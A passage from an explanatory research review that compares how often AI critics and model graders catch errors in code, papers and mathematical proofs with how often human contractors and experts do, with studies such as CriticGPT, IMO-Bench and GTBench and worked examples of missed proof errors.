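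The third reason, difficulty, should lead graders to miss errors that require keeping track of many things at once, such as invalid inferences and contradictions between distant parts of an answer. Unlike the other two, it doesn't particularly suggest that a critic would do better. In a side experiment with hard competition problems, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, and critiques from an early model made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues report that the critics could not spot the bugs either. They suspect the cause was an imbalance in computing effort, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution while the critic got only one attempt at each critique.

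So a critic should help most where people write short reviews or don't know the material, and least where the problem is hard. If the ranking is right, getting people to write longer reviews could also close part of the gap without a model, though the study didn't test this.

### What each set of bugs leaves out

The study used two sets of bugs, and how OpenAI collected each set affects the comparison. The first, "Human Detected Bugs", consists of mistakes that ChatGPT made by itself. A person had already caught every bug in this set, because an example was included only if the original rater had given the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

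The effect of this can be large. Suppose that half of all natural bugs are easy, so that any one reviewer notices them 90% of the time, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A typical reviewer then catches 50% of all bugs. But the bugs that a first reviewer reports are 90% easy ones, and a second reviewer looking at only those will catch

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%.

These numbers are invented, but the real set is skewed in the same direction. McAleese and colleagues found that its bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and that people's critiques of them were more often comprehensive.

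The second set, "Human Inserted Bugs", is biased against the critics. The contractors had access to a critic while they worked, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. If it didn't, they were to try a trickier bug. If the critic misses a bug with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the bug has a 1 − (1 − *p*)³ chance of passing this test. A bug that the critic misses 10% of the time has a 27% chance of passing, and one that it misses half the time has an 88% chance. The rule screens out most of the bugs that the critic nearly always catches, but keeps many that it catches more often than not. OpenAI did not enforce the rule strictly, and the critic was ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT, not the final version.

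The comparison also favours CriticGPT, because most of its training examples came from the same insertion procedure as the test bugs. Without the search step, it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among inserted bugs. But ChatGPT also beat the contractors, without this advantage.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 62.8% of the time on human-detected bugs. Much of that drop may come from how OpenAI selected the bugs. Neither set contains natural mistakes that a person looked at and passed, which are the errors that matter most here.

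### Two comparisons that both came to 63%

The paper's abstract and OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), both give a figure of 63% for human-detected bugs, but they seem to disagree about what it measures. In the abstract, it is how often raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones, while in the announcement it is how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.

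A table in the paper's appendix supports both claims. On human-detected bugs, it lists 62.8% for CriticGPT against people and 62.7% against ChatGPT. The intervals around these figures are 69% confidence intervals, about half as wide as the usual 95% ones, but 95% intervals would also exclude 50%.

The 63% comes from raters judging whole critiques, including their nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, so it should not be read as a difference in how many bugs each side caught. If CriticGPT beats people and ChatGPT by the same margin, raters presumably found human and ChatGPT critiques about equally good on these bugs. ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs, but people's critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. OpenAI likewise attributes CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT partly to having fewer of both.

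### Answers that a person had rated "flawless"

One part of the study covers naturally occurring errors that people had passed. McAleese and colleagues took a large number of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless" and had CriticGPT write one critique of each, without the search step. Most of the tasks did not involve code, although CriticGPT had trained on code. When a critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view.

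In 24% of these cases the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any critique and lowered the rating by a similar amount only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show that critiques make people four times as good at finding missed errors.

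The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. The confirmed problems reach 6% of all the answers only if the critic flagged at least a quarter of them. If it flagged a tenth, they would come to 2.4%, fewer than a second unaided rater would have reported. The paper doesn't give what share of answers the critic flagged.

The reviewers who produced the 24% figure had also read the critique, which may have pointed out a real error or led them to see one that wasn't there. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem. A fairer test would give the flagged answers to a second group without the critiques. If that group marked down 15% of them, for example, then 15 of the 24 points would come from the critic's choice of which answers to recheck, and only nine from reading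 its comments.

In the other 76% of cases, the contractor did not confirm a serious problem. The critique may have been wrong, right about a minor problem, or right about a serious one that the contractor dismissed.

The audit does show that the critic led people to hundreds of problems in answers that another person had approved. Reviewers may have been wrong about some of them, but persuasion alone is a hard way to explain so many. The audit also suggests that a critic could help decide, with little effort, which approved answers deserve a second look. When OpenAI used its reward model to select the answers with the highest-scoring critiques, reviewers found problems more often and the critiques contained fewer hallucinations.

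### From CriticGPT to code review at OpenAI

According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), research like CriticGPT shaped OpenAI's later methods, but CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. Its successor, a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models, can read the whole codebase and run the code. OpenAI accepted more missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time.

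When this reviewer comments on a proposed change at OpenAI, the author alters the code in 52.7% of cases. The author had already submitted the code, so many of these cases presumably involve problems the author had overlooked. But authors also change code to satisfy a reviewer or to tidy it up, and those who ignore a comment may be wrong, so the figure roughly indicates how often the comments are useful but doesn't measure their precision.

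Trębacz and colleagues also tested recall on issues that an earlier review model had raised and people had verified. Unlike the human-detected set, this one contains only issues that a model had already found, so it cannot show what models miss.

### Errors in peer-reviewed papers

Published research is a harder test than chatbot answers, because the authors and usually several reviewers have already read it. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from three leading AI research venues. One copy of the model searched for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or invalid derivations, and a second copy rechecked them and removed any it classified as false positives.

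The team then examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 as real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. Most were minor, but they judged 86 substantive, meaning the mistake could change a result or mislead a reader.

One paper claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite, which is false in general. (A matrix *M* is positive semidefinite if *x*ᵀ*Mx* is never negative for any vector *x*.) For example, if *A* has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and *B* has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), both are positive semidefinite, but *x*ᵀ*ABx* = −1 for *x* = (1, −2). Anyone who has taken a linear algebra course could confirm this in a few minutes, so the reviewers probably passed the claim because they were not checking every line.

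Another miss looks more like a gap in knowledge. A paper on optimal control bounded the ratio of the probabilities that two methods give to an action, where one method always picks a specific action and the other picks uniformly from a continuous range. The uniform method gives any single action a probability of zero, so the ratio does not exist. The mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. In a third paper, the checker flagged an inference in the proof of a theorem about graphs, and the person who reviewed the flag built a counterexample showing that the theorem itself was false.

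In the terms used earlier, the first two are misused concepts and the third is an invalid inference. Mistakes in mathematics and formulas made up 54% of everything the checker flagged across the 2,500 papers. The checker was somewhat better at catching mathematical mistakes than other kinds. When Bianchi and colleagues inserted 90 mistakes into copies of their own papers, it caught 66.7% of the mathematical ones and 60% overall.

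No people searched for the same 90 mistakes, so the recall figure can't be compared directly with human performance. The confirmed flags show errors that reviewers let through, but peer reviewers are overworked and nobody asks them to verify every formula, whereas the contractors in the CriticGPT study had only to find errors. The checker study's own authors confirmed the flags with the checker's explanation in front of them, as in the "flawless" audit. That matters little where a counterexample settles the question, but more where they had to decide whether a mistake was substantive.

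The checker and the people often disagreed about which mistakes were substantive. The checker labelled only 62 of the 86 substantive mistakes correctly, so a person who read only the flags marked substantive to save time would have missed the other 24. It also called the false claim about matrices minor. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models find problems in mathematics papers, notes a similar tendency to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since either can involve just a couple of symbols.

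Larger automated searches are hard to interpret without this sort of checking. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports error rates from 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field, in a search of more than 65,000 mathematics papers. The GPT-5 checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the AI papers it checked. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in error rates, but most of it probably comes from differences in what each system counts as an error.

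### FrontierMath's corrected problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) say in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but had not finished a full human review. The corrected version came out on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

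Models evidently found many of these faults, but Epoch does not say how many of the 147 were found through AI-assisted flags and how many by people during the review. The rise from 5% to 42% is also not a clean comparison of human and machine checking, because the 2024 sample came from an earlier version of the collection and the two reviews may have had different standards for what needed correcting. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical", the sort a reviewer can easily miss in a problem that takes a specialist hours or days to solve.

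By 2026 models could also find errors by solving the problem and comparing answers, which most reviewers did not have time to do. Epoch AI reports that after the corrections Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 87% of the easier FrontierMath tiers and 88% of the hardest one, and that models generally scored higher than before. Presumably some of their earlier "wrong" answers had been right. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two definite cases. While testing GPT-5.2, Epoch found faults in two problems, and several models deserved credit for answers it had marked as incorrect.

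People can find such errors too. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how its writer noticed that the first public example problem, about Artin's primitive root conjecture, made no sense as stated. The problem's author agreed that a formula in it was nonsense and corrected it. Apparently nobody had reported the error before. If Epoch had simply asked more mathematicians to recheck the problems, they might also have found some of the faults that turned up in 2026.

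## Errors that human experts catch and model graders miss

The CriticGPT study compared models with ordinary contractors, but people who grade mathematical proofs are usually specialists, and models look weaker beside them. The comparison in proof grading is fairly direct because models and experts judge exactly the same text. But the experts' verdicts usually serve as the reference labels, as in ProcessBench, so these comparisons show a lot about what models miss and very little about what experts miss.

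### An automatic grader with the solution in hand

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. One test has 60 problems that each require a full proof. Experts graded 14 models' proofs on the olympiad's 0-to-7 scale.

The team, at Google DeepMind, also built an automatic grader by prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro. The grader receives the problem, the proof, a reference solution and a marking guide for that problem. It can give 7 points for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for substantial progress listed in the marking guide, or 0. The team instructed it to check every step and to be careful with solutions that only "pretend" to be correct.

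Luong and colleagues compared the experts' average grade for each of the 14 models with the automatic grader's average. The correlation was 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones (1 would mean the averages lie exactly on a rising straight line). For 170 internal systems from Google DeepMind's olympiad project, it was 0.87.

A grader can reach correlations this high and still misgrade many individual proofs. Suppose it is typically off by 2 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over 30 proofs, most of these errors cancel out, and the average is typically off by 2/√30, or about 0.37 points, which is 5% of the scale. The experts' averages on the harder problems ranged from 2.9% to 65.7% of the available points, so errors of this size would barely change the models' ranking.

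A correlation is also unaffected by constant bias. If a grader gave every proof one point too many, its correlation with the experts' scores would not change. This matters here because Luong and colleagues report that their grader tends to overestimate scores.

A separate test of single proofs used 1,000 solutions to the harder problems. Each solution has an expert's grade, which falls into one of four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The models saw only the problem and the proof. OpenAI's o3 did best, matching the expert's category in 54.0% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it in 44.3%. The version of Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad matched it in 50.2%, so a model that writes good proofs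 is not necessarily good at grading them.

For these results, unlike the correlations, the models had to grade each proof on its own merits and without the reference solution or marking guide. Luong and colleagues name both causes but do not separate their effects. The 54.0% is also not a measure of missed errors, since a grader can choose the wrong category by being too harsh.

### An invalid step that looks like a substitution

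An appendix to the same paper prints an error that the automatic grader accepted even though it had the reference solution. The problem gives four positive numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *t* with 2(*x* + *y* + *z* + *t*) ≥ *xyzt*, and asks for a proof that *x*² + *y*² + *z*² + *t*² ≥ *xyzt*. If *S* is the sum of the four numbers and *P* is their product, the proof starts from two true statements:

- 2*S* ≥ *P*, which the problem gives.
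- *S* ≥ 4 × ⁴√*P*, which is the standard inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.

It then "substitutes" the second into the first and concludes that 8 × ⁴√*P* ≥ *P*.

This does not follow, because the two statements only give lower bounds on 2*S* and don't establish which bound is larger. If *x* = 81 and the other three numbers are 1, then *S* = 84 and *P* = 81. The given condition holds, because 168 ≥ 81, but 8 × ⁴√81 = 24, which is less than 81. The proof replaced *S* with something smaller, whereas replacing it with something larger would have been valid.

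The expert gave the proof 0 points. The grader restated the step, described it as a substitution that yields the new inequality, and moved on. Luong and colleagues print only this part of its verdict, so its final score is unclear. The statement to be proved is true, so checking the conclusion would not have raised suspicion either. A valid proof can use *x*² + *y*² + *z*² + *t*² ≥ *S*²/4 and then treat *S* ≥ 8 and *S* < 8 separately.

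This is an invalid inference, as defined earlier. Luong and colleagues call such errors "specious" and say that the grader often fails to identify them, though they give no rate. They also describe the missed errors as "high-level" logical errors, but that term is slightly odd for a mistake in a single line. The error is hard to see because every formula in the line is familiar and the step resembles a routine one.

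They also write that the grader shows potential for noticing nuances that human graders might overlook, but they give no example. In the appendix's only other example, the expert gave a largely correct proof 6 points, while the grader gave it 0 because a lemma was false as stated. The grader was right about the lemma, but the missing condition was easy to supply, and the expert's 6 suggests that the expert penalized the error lightly rather than missed it. A later section covers false flags of this kind.

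### When the expert and the models disagree

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had newer models grade the same 1,000 proofs using the same four scores. The models saw the reference solution but not the marking guide. Grayzel counted 6 or more points as a pass. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the expert on whether a proof passed 85.5% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 84.0% of the time. These rates are only 12.5 to 14 points above the 71.5% that a grader would get by failing every proof.

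The printed scores are enough to work out which way each model's disagreements went. The first two models below graded only the sample of 200, and the other three, which are cheaper open models, graded all 1,000.

| Grader | Passed a proof that the expert failed | Failed a proof that the expert passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25 of 143 (17%) | 4 of 57 (7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 29 of 143 (20%) | 3 of 57 (5%) |
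| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 of 659 (10%) | 64 of 341 (19%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 of 659 (18%) | 38 of 341 (11%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 of 659 (28%) | 16 of 341 (5%) |

When the two expensive models disagreed with the expert, they were usually more lenient. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much stricter, so leniency varies by model.

Grayzel then examined the strictest way of combining the three cheap models, which passes a proof only if all three pass it. This rule disagreed with the expert on 121 proofs. It failed 76 that the expert had passed. In the other 45 cases, all three models passed a proof that the expert had failed.

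A stronger model, GPT-5.5, re-graded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any of the earlier grades.

| Type of dispute | Re-graded | GPT-5.5 agreed with the expert | GPT-5.5 agreed with the three models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models passed, expert failed | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Models failed, expert passed | 15 | 7 | 8 |

Grayzel writes that GPT-5.5 backed the expert slightly more often in both kinds of dispute, but the counts show this only for the first. Neither result is far from an even split. A fair coin tossed 25 times has about a one-in-five chance of landing heads at least 15 times.

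Many of the 45 lenient passes also result from the scale. In 32 of them the expert gave 4 or 5 points, which the models could not give. A model that judged a proof mostly right but incomplete had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 is a pass. It may therefore have detected the same gap as the expert and rounded up. In Luong and colleagues' four categories, an expert's 4 and a model's 6 would count as agreement, because both are "almost correct". The other 13 proofs, which the expert gave 3 points or fewer, are more likely to be real misses. The same rounding must also inflate the lenient column in the table of individual models, but Grayzel gives no breakdown to show by how much.

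GPT-5.5 is a weak arbiter. It had to use the same four scores, so it could not settle a dispute about whether a proof deserved 4 points or 6. In the first kind of dispute, whenever it agreed with the expert that a proof should fail, it gave 0 or 1, and its scores differed from the expert's by 2.9 points on average, so they still disagreed about how bad the proof was.

In its explanations, GPT-5.5 also tended to accept the outline of an argument and then base its judgment on one technical question, such as whether an olympiad proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. That is partly a matter of convention, and the marking guide might settle it, but GPT-5.5 did not have the guide.

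The most serious problem is that an arbiter can miss the same errors the judges miss, as Sonnet and Gemini often did in Shi and colleagues' study. If this holds for proofs, GPT-5.5 will sometimes have accepted the same bad step as the three cheap models, and the figure of 15 out of 25 understates how often the expert was right. Having other experts grade the disputed proofs blind would be a much better test.

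In eight cases, an expert passed a proof that the models rejected, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the models. These cases are the closest either paper comes to evidence that experts overlooked flaws, but someone would have to read the eight proofs to find out whether the experts missed anything.

### Misstated theorems in graph theory

Neither of these studies counts errors by type. Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026), in *GTBench*, do record types, though on a small scale. They gave five models 63 problems in graph theory, the mathematics of networks made of points and connecting lines. Eleven of the problems ask for proofs at graduate level. Three people with long experience of grading graduate mathematics judged every answer to these eleven, and so did GPT-4o. All of them had a reference solution. For each wrong answer they also chose a type of failure:

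- a theorem or concept that the model invented or misstated
- the right method with an error in applying it
- the wrong method
- an argument that stops before its conclusion
- a refusal to answer.

One problem concerned cycles of even length in graphs with many connections. The proof uses a theorem about bipartite subgraphs. (A graph is bipartite if its points fall into two groups and every connection runs between the groups, so all its cycles have even length.) Two of the three experts found that four of the models had invented this theorem or stated it wrongly. GPT-4o marked those answers as using the wrong method.

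Nader and colleagues say this is consistent with the hypothesis that the judge struggles with subtle definitional errors in long proofs. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weaker than it may appear, because GPT-4o still marked these answers as wrong and only misidentified the reason. As with some of the correct rejections in AdvancedMathBench, the wrong explanation could still mislead a reader into checking the choice of method instead of the statement of the theorem.

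The experts and GPT-4o differed in similar ways on other problems. In the connectivity proofs, the experts reported both faulty execution and unfinished arguments, while GPT-4o reported only faulty execution. Nader and colleagues suggest that models often reach the key step but don't finish the last case or the induction, and that people are better able to notice this.

GPT-4o accepted some proofs that the experts rejected. When the models writing the proofs received only the question, GPT-4o accepted 27% of Mistral Large 3's proofs, while the experts accepted 12% on average. It accepted 9% of Llama 3.3 70B's proofs, and the experts accepted none. The rates for GPT-5's proofs were similar, at 82% for GPT-4o and 81% for the experts. But when the models had instructions to reason step by step, GPT-4o rejected all of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's proofs, while the experts accepted 18%. Those proofs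 averaged more than 7,600 words, and GPT-4o may have rejected them because of their length.

The experts also disagreed with one another. On the answers without step-by-step instructions, average agreement was 0.68 between two experts and 0.50 between an expert and GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The gap is moderate, and with 11 problems, one or two changed verdicts would shift these numbers noticeably.

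### Errors that authors and referees found

Research papers are a harder test, because a single flaw may sit in many pages of otherwise sound mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues' set contains 109 author-corrected errors from such papers. In one paper, the author explained that the proof of a lemma had ignored one of the two equations that define a surface, and that it was no longer known whether the main result was true. In another, a reader had pointed out a mistake in a lemma's calculations, but the main results still held.

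GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the 109 errors in the set, even when Barkallah and colleagues combined eight runs under the either rule. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, although some may have been right. The comparison with people is indirect because the papers' authors and readers could take as long as they needed, and nobody has measured how many of the errors a mathematician would find in an afternoon.

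The team tried two ways of using the model. In the first, the model read the paper and listed errors. In the second, it rewrote the proof as a series of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checked each module separately. The second method caught more of the errors in research papers. On the much shorter olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify, the two methods caught about the same share.

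An olympiad solution shows how the second method can help. Early on, it proves that a certain set never contains both a number and its negative. A later lemma wrongly takes this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The model detected the difference once the earlier statement was placed next to the lemma. This suggests that models miss some errors because the relevant statements are far apart, not because they are difficult.

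Barkallah and colleagues' second set contains 24 errors from referee reports on AI-written proofs. When asked for errors, GPT-5.5 found 54% of them in one run, missing about 11 that the referees had caught. The prompt also told it to check definitions and cited results and to look for counterexamples, and it could search the web. Further runs barely helped, so it seems to have missed the same errors each time. With separate modules, one run found 66%, and more runs raised this to 71%.

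A capable model from 2026, working with detailed instructions, still missed a large share of the flaws that specialists considered worth reporting. Like OpenAI's "Human Detected Bugs", this set contains only errors that people reported, so it cannot show whether people or models find more errors overall. The errors that Barkallah and colleagues print include an incorrect definition from the theory of operator algebras and a proof's claim, made without calculation or argument, that a certain transformation reverses a relation.

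### Tests that label the type of error

To measure how well experts and models catch each type of error, researchers need naturally occurring errors labeled by type, which at least two groups have collected. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students with competition experience check model-written solutions to 204 problems, most of them from olympiads. The students classified flawed reasoning as guessing, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors or other logical fallacies. The false substitution in the IMO-Bench example would count as a mishandled inequality.

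Guessing includes testing a few cases and treating the pattern as proven. In an example from Luong and colleagues, o3 had to find every increasing function that satisfies a certain equation. It assumed the function was a straight line, found the one line that works, and gave it as the only solution. The answer was correct, but the proof did not cover any other kind of function.

On the 146 problems in Guo and colleagues' set that ask for an answer, the models got 80.1% right, but the graduate students judged the reasoning sound in only 39.7%. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. Guo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which model judges tended to overlook logical fallacies. They leave calculation errors out of the instructions for their own automatic checker because a model can often handle them by calling a calculation tool.

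*LSR-Ben* covers science and logic instead of mathematics. Three annotators looked for the first error in each of 3,595 solutions and labelled its type. When they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their minds, so their final judgments were not independent. The mix of error types differs greatly between subjects.

| Type of first error | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Whole set |
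| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False outside knowledge | 43.5% | 13.0% | 19.6% | 12.1% |
| Contradicts the given facts | 5.8% | 9.7% | 12.3% | 9.4% |
| Calculation | 4.7% | 46.5% | 18.4% | 8.8% |
| Invalid logic | 26.2% | 28.6% | 44.1% | 65.1% |
| Other | 19.9% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 4.6% |

This mix can change a critic's overall recall even if the critic stays the same. For example, a critic that catches 90% of calculation errors and 60% of all others would catch about 74% of the errors in chemistry but only 61% of those in biology. A person who knows the subject would therefore add more in biology. The *LSR-Ben* results also suggest that the kind of model matters, since process reward models tended to overlook errors and general language models tended to report too many.

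### Which types experts still catch more often

The strongest evidence that experts catch errors model graders miss is for invalid inferences that look like routine steps. Luong and colleagues had experts and their grader judge the same proofs. They print one such error and say the grader often misses others like it. The evidence is weaker for misstated definitions and theorems, and comes mainly from one graph-theory problem in which the model rejected the answers but gave a different reason than the experts did. The same study hints that experts are better at noticing when a proof ends before covering its last case, but again the difference is more in the diagnosis than in the verdict. None of this work suggests that experts are better at catching calculation errors.

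All of this evidence by error type comes from older models (GPT-4o from 2024, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025). Models from 2026 (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5) still passed proofs that experts rejected and missed errors that experts reported, but those results are not broken down by error type, so it is an inference that the newer models miss the same types. Developers have released stronger models since then, and step-by-step errors such as the false substitution may well be among the first that better models learn to catch.

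## Sound reasoning that critics mark as wrong

When a critic flags a step that the labellers marked correct, most tests count it as a false flag. But the critic may have invented the error, made a fair but trivial remark, asked for more rigour than the task requires, or found a real error that the labellers missed. These cases affect a person who relies on the critic in very different ways.

### Four objections to one proof

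Here is a made-up proof that if *p* is an odd prime, then *p*² − 1 is a multiple of 24:

- Step 1: *p*² − 1 = (*p* − 1)(*p* + 1).
- Step 2: Since *p* is odd, *p* − 1 and *p* + 1 are consecutive and even, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8.
- Step 3: Since *p* is prime, it is not a multiple of 3, so either *p* − 1 or *p* + 1 is.
- Step 4: The product is a multiple of both 8 and 3, so it is a multiple of 24.

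Suppose the labellers marked every step as correct, and a critic then raised four objections.

| Critic's comment | Kind of flag | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 2 fails for *p* = 7, because neither 6 nor 8 is a multiple of 4. | Invented error | 8 is a multiple of 4. |
| In step 2, the two numbers are consecutive even numbers, not consecutive numbers. | Nitpick | True, but the argument is unaffected. |
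| Step 4 should explain that 8 and 3 have no common factor. | Stricter standard | True, but many courses would let a student skip this. |
| Step 3 fails for *p* = 3, where *p*² − 1 is only 8. | True error missing from the labels | The claim holds only for primes greater than 3. |

Only the comment about *p* = 7 is untrue, but a test that relies on the labels would count all four against the critic. That includes the comment about *p* = 3, which is the most useful because it shows that the claim is false as stated.

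The objection to step 4 may be fair in a first course on number theory, where that explanation could be the point of the exercise, but in a research paper the explanation would be clutter. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, describes similar flags from a proof-checking model, including complaints about mismatched conventions and demands for unnecessary generality. A person had to separate these from the real errors, and the author did not measure how often the person sorted them incorrectly.

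An expert gave the IMO-Bench proof with the false lemma 6 points and the automatic grader gave it 0, a disagreement that was also about grading standards.

### Flags on proofs that experts had passed

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) read the critics' flags on the 1,000 expert-graded proofs from IMO-Bench. They counted a proof as sound only if the expert gave it all 7 points.

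One method has a model check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof if any check finds an error. This applies the either rule to one model's repeated checks. With GPT-5-mini, the method raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from about 66% (calculated from the printed scores) to 82%, and the share of supposedly sound proofs rejected from 8% to 15%.

Huang and colleagues then read some of the rejections of supposedly sound proofs and sorted them by what the model had objected to.

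| Model | Rejections read | Unfounded objection | Minor error | Serious error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Of the 50 rejections by the three stronger models, 27 pointed to a serious error that the expert had apparently missed, and only 8 were unfounded. Nearly all of the small Qwen model's rejections were unfounded. If the 20 rejections by GPT-5-mini were typical, it raised unfounded objections to about 3% of the supposedly sound proofs, not 15%, and about 7.5% of those proofs contained a serious error.

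These numbers should be treated with caution because the samples are small and Huang and colleagues classified the flags themselves, and a high count of serious errors makes their method look better. Their "serious" category also includes skipped steps that are hard to fill in, so some of those 27 cases may be disputes about rigour. The results would be more convincing if other experts, without seeing the flags, graded the same proofs mixed with proofs that no model had rejected.

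In Grayzel's re-grading of disputed proofs from the same set, GPT-5.5 also failed about half of the proofs that the models had failed and the expert had passed, which supports the same conclusion. If the labels contain this many mistakes, they lower the scores of strong critics most. A weak critic seldom finds the errors that the labellers missed, so its score on proofs labelled sound is roughly right.

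### The Princeton teaching-assistant study

A model can also identify the same errors as a person and still give a much lower grade. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Help*, using an undergraduate course on economics and computing. They sampled 30 students' submissions for the hardest proof question from one assignment, which had five parts that built on one another. Three graduate and three undergraduate teaching assistants shared the grading. Each submission got one grade from a graduate assistant, one from an undergraduate assistant and one from a model.

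On the model side, two copies of OpenAI's o3-mini graded independently, and a third chose the better result. All three had the marking guide and the instructor's solution. Graders rated the quality of the solution and the quality of the writing separately, choosing from several described levels for each. In a sample guide from the course, solution quality is scored from 0 to 8 points. A fully correct answer gets 8, and one that has all the main ideas but minor problems in its logic gets 6.5.

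The table shows how often two graders chose the same level for solution quality.

| Part | Graduate and undergraduate | Graduate and model | Undergraduate and model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 96.67% | 100.00% | 96.67% |
| B | 100.00% | 73.33% | 73.33% |
| C | 73.33% | 63.33% | 63.33% |
| D | 70.00% | 66.67% | 46.67% |
| E | 93.33% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| **All parts** | **86.67%** | **67.33%** | **62.67%** |

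Much of the gap comes from part E, where the graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 28 of the 30 submissions, but the graduate assistants and the model agreed on only 10. On the other four parts, the graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed 85% of the time, and the graduate assistants and the model agreed 76% of the time.

Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that later parts are harder for a model to grade because the grader has to decide how far to forgive mistakes carried over from earlier parts. ProcessBench avoids that decision because its task is only to find the first error, but someone grading homework has to make it. With just one question, we can't tell whether the trouble with part E came from its position or its content. The assistants agreed with each other least on parts C and D, so their disagreement did not simply grow as the question went on.

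On reading the disputed cases, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the model had three habits.

Often the critic correctly identified a mistake but graded it more harshly, apparently because the guide left room for judgment about what counts as minor. The errors are real, so these cases are not strictly false flags, but the scores would still distort training data if a developer used them.

It also marked students down for omitting steps that the course allowed them to skip. In the proof about primes, the equivalent would be marking down step 4 for not mentioning common factors. The students had learned the course's conventions in class, but the model had only the information in its prompt.

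Sometimes it gave a lower grade because the student's approach was very different from the instructor's, even though the prompt said twice that the answer did not have to match. For example, a student could prove the claim about primes greater than 3 by listing the eight remainders such a prime can leave when divided by 24 and checking that the square of each leaves a remainder of 1. This proof is complete but has almost nothing in common with the factorization above, so a grader that compares the two line by line will find most of the expected steps missing.

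There is little evidence that withholding the instructor's solution would correct this last tendency. In earlier trials on other problems from the course, Mahinpei and colleagues compared prompts on long-answer submissions without mistakes. The model gave the same level for solution quality as the human grader on 52% of them when it had the instructor's solution and on 48% when it didn't. When it had a graded example instead, the figure fell to 5%. The trials were small, so the difference between 48% and 52% isn't meaningful, but even with the best prompt, the model seems to have marked down almost half of the proofs in which the human grader found no fault.

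The study's only reference grades came from the assistants, so some of the model's harsher grades may have been justified. When two assistants disagreed about a submission, it was often because one had missed an error, and both could have missed the same error. The model is also old, and Mahinpei and colleagues don't say how often each habit occurred.

In a second part of the study, 13 former assistants from the course ranked written feedback without knowing who or what had written it. They often found the model's comments useful on submissions with major errors, but they found them long and unnecessary on largely correct work. When neither assistant had written any feedback, the rankers preferred writing their own to using the model's in 60 of 112 rankings.

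### Adding requirements, or accepting half of one

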